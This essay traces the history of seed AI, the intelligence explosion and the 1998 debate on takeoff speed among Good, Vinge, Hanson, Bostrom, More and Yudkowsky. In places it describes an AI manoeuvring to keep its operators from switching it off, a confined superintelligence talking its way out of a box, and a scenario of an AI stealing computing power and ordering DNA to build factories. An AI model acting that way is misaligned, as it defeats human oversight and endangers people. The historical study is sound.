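# Seed AI and the sudden arrival of superintelligence: how transhumanists and singularitarians shaped AI safety

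## Good, Vinge and the transhumanists who took up their idea

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself until it exceeds human ability. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who began using it in the late 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out to build a seed AI. The idea is older than the term and belongs to a long argument over whether machines could pass human intelligence so fast that nobody has time to respond.

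Much of that argument took place among transhumanists, who think that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including those on intelligence and lifespan. They expected AI to lead to superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Their reason for thinking it might come suddenly goes back to a paragraph from 1965.

### Good's argument

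Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good did not intend the paper as a warning. He thought designers would first have to understand the brain better, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which has so far proved a good guess. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since people would not be designing them.

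The famous paragraph runs as follows, step by step:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
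5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did.

Others had come close to the idea before him. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann said that automata below a critical level of complexity can produce only simpler ones, while any automaton above it can produce something more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people, who should then expect the machines to take control. Good himself had written of an "explosion"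 in 1959, adding that the important thing would be to make the machines aim to serve human beings. Yudkowsky's later concept of Friendly AI includes the same requirement and adds that the AI's goals must stay good for humans through every round of self-improvement.

People tend to leave out the proviso about docility when they quote the paragraph. Even Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ends his quotation just before it. The proviso is odd because it requires only that the machine tell people how to control it, and such advice is worth little unless the machine is already on their side. By 1970 Good had thought harder about this. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who would not worry about losing their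 jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", much as they should with politicians, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

### The premise Good left out

Good uses the word "unquestionably" at the weakest step of his argument. Even if an ultraintelligent machine does design a better one, his paragraph doesn't establish how much better it would be or how hard the next improvement would be. Runaway improvement requires a further premise, roughly that each gain in intelligence makes the next gain at least as easy, and Good does not argue for it.

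If the first successor is 10 points better on some scale of ability and each later gain is half the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never reaches 20 points, however many rounds the machines go through. If each gain instead equals the last and takes just as long, ability climbs at a steady rate. For anything like an explosion, the gains have to grow or the rounds have to get shorter.

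The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in the designers' intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design. Yudkowsky calls the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in a pile of uranium depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

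The output rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication factor can therefore produce a reaction that people have time to watch and shut down, as Fermi's team did after twenty-eight minutes, or one that is over before anyone can act. Yudkowsky warns that a reactor is not a mind and that he is not arguing by analogy, but the distinction between the multiplication factor and the time each cycle takes still applies to AI. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software can repeat the cycle quickly, unlike one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

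People who disagree about the intelligence explosion mostly disagree about these returns. On a pessimistic view, the easy discoveries are gone, each further step in ability takes exponentially more effort, and self-improvement stalls. On a middle view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, machines gradually take over a share of the world's research, which speeds up growth, but no single AI contributes much compared with an economy of seven billion people. This view also shows a gap in Good's definition. He compares his machine with any one person, but large industries design computers, and a machine could outdo the best engineer alive without outdoing the industry.

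Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as they had needed to reach *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence do not seem to be exponentially harder to achieve. He adds that an AI could use scientific advances to improve its own mind, whereas people have never been able to use them to get bigger brains or faster neurons.

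In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this line of argument assumes too much growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity every two years or so, held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip makers kept adding people and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of their research.

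But the chip figures also show that progress kept its pace for four decades, even as research got much harder, because the research effort grew to match. In Good's loop, machines would supply that effort, so the dispute is about whether machine researchers would multiply and improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. The data on fossil skulls and drug approvals don't measure that.

### Vinge's forecast

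Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known name. He recalls in an interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel and then wrote a 900-word piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. Ten years later, NASA asked him to give a talk at a symposium in Ohio. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

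A friend had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

Good had written only of machines. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
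- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do so as a whole.
- Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, on which every route except the biological one depends. He also suspected that AI was the hard way to reach superintelligence. Evolution had already solved the worst problems in humans, he reasoned, so building on people ought to be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that match them. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it was already under way. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers.

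Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. A minority at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence had suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. If that was true, or if machines cannot think at all, Vinge expected hardware progress to start levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. There would be some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

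Vinge was less definite about speed than his reputation suggests. He thought the runaway would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far, and that it might surprise even the researchers who set it off while adjusting a few parameters. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, "or a day or two", and admitted that he had only analogies to go on. His main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still might differ from us as much as we differ from animals. This analogy makes a large change plausible, but it does not show whether the change would take days or decades. Vinge returned to the subject in 1998, when he ranked the possible scenarios.

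### Why Vinge doubted confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed that either barriers or rules would make this possible.

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that physical barriers would not hold a superhuman AI. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a thin data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years inside the house take about five minutes outside. The example involves only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. He suspected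 that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach a single human insight even in a thousand years.

The thought experiment shows that the prisoner would have ample time to plan. It gives weaker support for the claim that the guards must act on what they read, since they still read and act at their own pace and could refuse to act at all. Vinge's case is stronger if the guards want something from the machine, as they presumably do, since they built it.

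Vinge objected to safety rules on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He thought bans would fail for a similar reason. Even if every government feared the outcome, each advance would bring such a large military and commercial advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Competition would favour dangerous machines less strongly if safe designs performed nearly as well, or if the leading developers all accepted the same limits.

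Vinge thought Good had described the runaway well but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is fair to Good's 1965 paragraph, but less fair to what Good wrote in 1970 about the power switch. Vinge considered human extinction possible, but he thought people could still influence what happened. He wrote that small things trigger avalanches and that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions, even if nobody can be sure what the right nudge would be.

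### The Extropians

An audience for this kind of thinking already existed. In the late summer of 1988, the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, which covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and copying human minds into computers. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, the magazine started the social network behind an email list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994.

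The word "extropy" is a play on entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians seek to increase extropy, and More presented their philosophy as one brand of transhumanism. An earlier version, which survives in the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy*, has five headings whose initials spell BEST DO IT SO: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what people can become.

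The Extropians were cheerful. The Observer (1995) found Extropian T-shirts, an Extropian handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!", along with an interest in Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. The Extropians also coined many words. The glossary that More (2001) posted to the email list includes "disasterbation", idly fantasising about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them. A group that had a word for this was unlikely to start from the dangers of AI, although the word doesn't cover people who do consider how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent it.

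The email list mattered more than the magazine for the later history of AI safety. Muehlhauser says that hundreds of discussions on the list produced new ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others later developed in public. But there is little evidence from the early years, because subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private and the surviving public archive seems to begin in 1996. Claims about who first had an idea before then rest largely on memory and on glossaries such as More's.

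### From believer to activist

"Singularitarian" is one of these coinages. According to *Lexicon of Terms*, a later copy of the Extropian glossary, Mark Plus, an Extropian who invented many of them, introduced it in 1991. At first it meant only a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity.

In a recollection quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says that he decided to build a Singularitarian movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a new mailing list as an offshoot of the Extropian one. Its members were to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky had heard three complaints about the parent list: too little on what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. So he vetted applicants, and he hoped to attract Internet tycoons and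 AI researchers as well as enthusiasts with spare time. He sent some subjects back to the Extropian list, including philosophy, ethics, and whether a given future is desirable in principle.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) newly defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. Yudkowsky stated that belief alone was no longer enough. The definition also required that the Singularity involve greater-than-human intelligence or some comparably drastic change, that it be a natural event brought about by people using technology rather than a religious one, and that it be for everybody. This last condition excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest of humanity behind, though someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity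 could still qualify by accepting the same fate.

That last condition is about fairness more than safety. In later usage, a singularitarian is someone who works to bring the Singularity about safely and steer it towards a good outcome. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the subject, went back to something closer to the 1991 meaning. For him, a singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life.

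### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different predictions. An old Extropian FAQ even applied it to the moment when technological progress is fastest and about to slow down. Yudkowsky sorted the serious uses into three schools in an essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007).

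| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly well | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they do, so the future beyond them is unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
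| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims mostly do not. For example, anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after that arrival, when the explosion school expects it to jump.

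Kurzweil's version rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an exponential trend in technological progress. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter about him, reports that he expects an AI able to do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in effective intelligence by 2045 as people merge with their machines. The name "singularity" fits this theory badly. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, but an exponential curve is finite at every point.

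Accelerating change doesn't need a machine that improves itself either. The pace can become startling even if people use each generation of tools to make the next. Yudkowsky's example is Hanson's 1998 model of an economy that runs on scanned and emulated human brains. That economy doubles in a matter of months, although no mind in it is smarter than a human.

The event horizon requires only one superhuman mind. If surgeons created a single superhumanly clever person, who then never created another, the argument for unpredictability would still apply in full. The argument is not very secure, because people who can't foresee a much stronger chess program's moves without playing at its level can still foresee that it will win.

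Only the intelligence explosion depends on self-improvement, because it consists of using intelligence to make more intelligence. Good described machines designing machines. Yudkowsky's 2007 example is people with brain implants who design better implants, so strictly speaking the claim requires a self-improving mind, and a machine is the most likely kind. Vinge does not fit neatly into one school. His essay contains the horizon, but he also writes that superhuman minds would create more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which is Good's runaway.

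### Seed AI and takeoff

Seed AI is a proposal for starting that runaway early. The process is called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a system's improvements make it better at making further improvements. In *Lexicon of Terms*, Yudkowsky adds that a seed AI can start with limited intelligence, as long as it has enough for open-ended improvement of its own source code.

Good's loop starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task. A seed AI only has to be good at redesigning itself, and may be worse than people at nearly everything else. If that is possible, the runaway could begin sooner and from a less impressive system, which observers might not recognise as dangerous. But the proposal depends on the extra assumptions that skill at improving an AI can develop ahead of general intelligence, and that the program will not run out of improvements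 it can make. Von Neumann had earlier described the same idea as a critical level of complexity, but he did not say where that level lies.

Recursive self-improvement in this sense is narrower than AI R&D acceleration, which is faster AI progress due to AI systems doing AI research. A company whose engineers use AI to build its next model is accelerating its research, even if no program rewrites itself.

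"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "foom", lasts hours, days or weeks, while a soft takeoff lasts years or longer and gives society time to react. Max More used the word "surge" for a slow Singularity that takes a few months to a few years. He thought this might happen if superintelligence developed more slowly than some expected, or if economic, cultural and political constraints held it back.

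These terms describe how long the transition takes, not when it begins, so a person can expect a hard takeoff in the next century or a soft one that starts tomorrow. Early singularitarians tended to expect the change to be both soon and sudden. The *Singularitarian FAQ*, a document from the movement's first years, says the nearest predictions of a hard takeoff fall between 2005 and 2010, and others are as late as 2030. It rules out an immediate one, saying that nanotechnology was not ready.

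That reservation concerns the physical world, which a hard takeoff must involve at some point, and Yudkowsky addresses it in his 2013 scenario. The AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, neither of which requires a new factory. Once it can work out how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours. It uses the resulting molecules to build molecular factories and then faster processors. The whole process can take only weeks if every stage works, and works quickly. Yudkowsky adds that whether a hard takeoff would be good or bad depends strictly on the AI's goals.

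## The 1998 debate on whether the change would be sudden

By 1998 futurists had been discussing the singularity for years, but Robin Hanson thought that hardly anyone had tested the idea. Hanson, the economist who doubted that any single AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and a regular on the Extropian list. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that such conversations rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test an idea. So he picked one version of the singularity, Vinge's, and invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then debate it on the list from 6 to 20 September.

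The invitees included Good, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, but none of these five sent a comment. Those who did were mostly transhumanists, along with a few science fiction writers and a quantum physicist. Although they were a friendly audience, they expressed a good deal of doubt. Extropy Online, the movement's web magazine, published the exchange and called the singularity "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

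### Bostrom's three claims

In his reply to the commenters, Vinge reduced his position to two points and did not mention speed in either. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it.

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, had found three claims in Vinge's essay:

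- **Verticality:** at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create superhuman AI.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Any of these could be true without the others. Bostrom asked whether a singularity would have happened if the first two came true but the world stayed predictable. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people stopped talking past one another. Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He guessed that the singularity would involve a hard takeoff, but he didn't define it that way.

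In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), Bostrom gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. He thought the software might take only a few more years once the hardware was adequate. He wrote that a superintelligence without nanotechnology would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but that important features of the world might still change in a very short time.

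Bostrom especially disliked the claim that the world after the singularity is unpredictable. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because no present action has foreseeable effects on it. He thought some things were foreseeable, such as that competing superintelligences would probably behave in economically rational ways. And since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would largely determine what the world became. He imagined the world settling into one of a small number of "tracks", each corresponding to a set of values that influential people might plausibly hold at the time.

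Bostrom therefore denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and adopt some worthier goal. In an example that now looks partly prophetic, he imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. The only implausible thing about it, he thought, was that it was "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" one. He allowed that a superintelligence might get unintended values by accident, but only if somebody made a serious mistake, and he thought it would otherwise have the values of its creators.

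The park bench example separates intelligence from goals, and much later work on AI risk depends on that separation. A designer could cause a similar outcome by accident, by specifying a goal badly, and Bostrom gave no reason in 1998 to think that such a mistake would be rare. By the time The New Yorker profiled him in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he was comparing humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

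In his comment, Yudkowsky took the opposite view of goals. He argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated someone, in his view, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree if suitably upgraded. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is not a matter of truth. Because Bostrom trusted an AI's designers and Yudkowsky trusted the AI itself, two of the people who later did most to publicise the danger of AI were both fairly relaxed about it in 1998.

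Several others joined Bostrom in disputing the claim of unpredictability. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid us, and lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from us. Vinge kept his intuition but admitted that he had no "killer argument". He also now found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Hanson accepted the milder wording, that progress would be less understandable, and moved on to what he now considered the central issue.

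### Hanson's objection to the timing

Hanson did not deny that machines might eventually surpass people. He wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), a post of 7 September, that most thoughtful people would accept that this could happen over a billion years. Vinge thought superhuman AI would probably arrive within a few decades and transform the world within a few years. Hanson wanted an argument for these much shorter timescales.

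The only one he could find was Vinge's analogy with evolution, which Hanson took to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. If growth in world output is a fair measure of progress, he had two objections from history:

1. Growth sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster.
2. Computer processors became vastly faster over the last century, and growth did not speed up much.

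He added that even if Vinge's principle were true, someone would still have to work out how much faster progress gets for a given increase in processor speed.

The first objection is weaker, because it shows only that other things can speed up growth, which Vinge had no need to deny. The second comes closer to testing his claim, and Finney concentrated on it in his reply. He suggested that there might be a threshold, and that computers still made up too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, they might then multiply humanity's problem-solving ability by thousands, and later by millions or billions.

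Hanson granted all this for the sake of argument. He reasoned that if total computing power is what counts, and it keeps growing at its present rate even when it dominates the economy, the doubling time would be perhaps two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to match Vinge's scenario.

An economy that doubles every two years grows thirty-two-fold in a decade, which is very fast by any ordinary standard. *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* (Hanson, June 1998) gives doubling times over recent centuries of roughly 70 years for population and 35 years for consumption per head, which together imply that total consumption doubled about every 23 years. But people would see a two-year doubling coming, and it is far slower than a transformation in a month. According to the abstract in Hanson's *Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, past trends suggested a switch to a fast mode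 of growth in about another century and a half, though a sufficiently broad technology might bring it forward.

Finney also replied that economic growth might be the wrong measure. He suggested that laboratories could produce new ideas far faster than society absorbs them, with some people racing ahead while others hang back. Hanson thought the economy had always worked this way, since there have always been more ideas than anyone could put to use.

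### Could the rate itself rise?

The two-year figure is based on the assumption that hardware keeps improving at the same rate even after machines do most of the thinking. People who believe in an intelligence explosion reject this assumption. Hanson knew of one attempt to quantify the alternative, in a web essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supposed that computer speeds double every two years and that computers as able as people take over the research. After the first doubling, the same researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2, 1, ½, ¼ … add up to four years, so speeds would double infinitely many times within four years.

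Hanson had described the general form of this argument in his written comment. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, which makes it 1% faster at the next redesign. If every redesign is equally hard, the intervals shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite:

T + T/1.01 + T/1.01² + … = 101T

So if the first step takes a month, intelligence becomes infinite in about eight and a half years. But if each redesign is also 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. Every step then takes a month, and intelligence grows exponentially at about 1% a month but never becomes infinite. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows.

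Hanson expected intelligence to become harder to improve. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the returns to further schooling eventually fall. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady pace. Computer tools had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips also became harder to design.

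Hanson also asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace in Yudkowsky's example. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time for computers should have fallen as the world's population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it was only that of hardware researchers, then doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone would expect that. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this loop had so far produced only exponential growth.

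Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback. He agreed that it was not plausible but considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. In the thread on *The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) replied that the example was still the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. He said Yudkowsky had to defend it against the criticisms if he wanted it to count as a lower bound on future growth.

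Hanson was right that a scenario that leaves out some sources of speed is not necessarily pessimistic if it also leaves out the rising difficulty of the work. But his own evidence also has a gap, because in all his examples people did the improving, and nobody could copy or edit a good engineer.

### More's surge

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted what was supposed to come next. He observed that most people Vinge spoke to found human-level AI harder to believe than what would follow it.

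More disputed two assumptions. One was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists have not yet managed to raise it. A fast machine mind might do as much as a community of researchers who divide up the work, but speed would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. The machine would also have to wait for the results of its experiments. Large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

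The other assumption was that everything would change within hours, days or weeks once a superintelligence existed. More thought a computer scientist would find this easier to believe than an economist would. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity, and he thought one or a few superintelligences would not speed up the economy much. He therefore expected a surge rather than a Singularity, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

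An AI might overcome the first objection because it can inspect and rewrite its own code, which no cognitive scientist can do with a brain, but this doesn't answer the second. A mind that improves overnight still has to order parts and persuade people, unless it can quickly build things for itself. Max More made an exception if nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. Much of the 1998 argument for a hard takeoff thus depended on technology that nobody had built.

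Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, raised the related question of whether one group could get so far ahead that it dominated everyone else. He thought this unlikely because there would be earlier prototypes and competing groups. He pointed out that even the United States had failed to use its early lead in nuclear weapons to stop others from developing them. A small group would also, he argued, lack the know-how to lead in every field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. An AI that could be copied easily would greatly lower that number. Sandberg left this possibility aside, saying that he had made few assumptions about ways of amplifying intelligence.

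### Vinge's ranking

Vinge told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He didn't expect it. On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message to the list, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), which sorted the possibilities into three kinds for planning purposes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Vinge then ranked specific scenarios from most to least likely, while calling any bet on them "really foolish":

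1. A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superorganism.

Vinge seems to have used the term fine-grained distribution for intelligence that develops across a great many small, networked processors. This is not a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, since no single program has to rewrite itself. The ranking also differs in emphasis from Vinge's 1993 essay, where he thought building on human minds was probably easier. Now he thought amplification might be slow to develop, though it could become explosive once it happened and might emerge unnoticed from research that seemed irrelevant. He thought Metaman would probably be "very gentle".

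Vinge gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even the scenario he ranked most likely had well under a 50% chance. He ranked complete failure above both of the gentler routes, which suggests he expected either a very sudden change or failure.

Vinge had explained the disappointing version in his reply to More, where he called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness then adds the same amount, so even exponential progress in chips yields only steady progress in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. He would bet on failure if they kept specifying every step, but he thought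 the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful hardware. The neural networks behind current AI fit the second description much better, because developers train them instead of writing them out rule by rule.

Vinge also described the hard takeoff he feared most. In this scenario, two states each believe that the first to build a superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours, when both take enormous risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

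This was not the analysis Hanson had asked for, and he conceded the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but it now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a specific AI

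On the second day of the debate, Yudkowsky posted parts of a long web essay to the list as *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He later announced the full essay, *Singularity Analysis*, describing it as a series of educated guesses drawn from his design for a seed AI. He called More's doubt about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised, because cognitive science could answer it.

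Yudkowsky's answer used three quantities. Power is the raw computing power available, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of it, and intelligence is the result. More intelligence lets the AI improve its own code, which raises efficiency and, in turn, intelligence. He expected the AI to get stuck for a while, until it understood its own architecture. He then expected a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and pass it without stopping.

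Yudkowsky described two cases. In the first, the programmers are clumsy, and their initial crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it learns to run as efficiently as a brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1% of the machine, and it can use the other 99% to improve further. In the second, the programmers are very good, and the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It then has little waste to recover and no spare hardware, so it might stay at human level for years, though he thought ten at most.

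This mechanism is real, and it implies that the worse the first programmers are, the more sudden the takeoff will be. But Yudkowsky had no figures for any of the three quantities. He said that nobody knew how much power a seed AI needs, and that the right combination could produce a bottleneck almost anywhere. The model allows either a snap or a long stall, and he favored the snap because of his own sense of how such a program would behave.

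Hanson challenged that sense on 10 September. Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures. Hanson replied that, if so, the big wins would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that much of the skill must consist of many small insights that take years to collect. One of Yudkowsky's big wins was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that looked for new problem-solving rules. According to Hanson, Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to gather knowledge in small pieces, which he was doing in a project called Cyc.

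Lenat turned out to be a poor guide, since neural networks, another item on Yudkowsky's list, later took AI much further than Cyc did. But neural networks first needed many more years of hardware improvements and many smaller discoveries, so their history doesn't fit either man's view very well.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about evolution. Yudkowsky saw long periods of stability broken by leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, and cited new research that questioned whether evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. Hanson replied that such breakthroughs had changed growth rates, not levels. The Cro-Magnon population grew faster than its predecessors for a long time, but it did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He concluded that history gave some support to a future jump in the growth rate, but not to what he called "AI gods in a few weeks".

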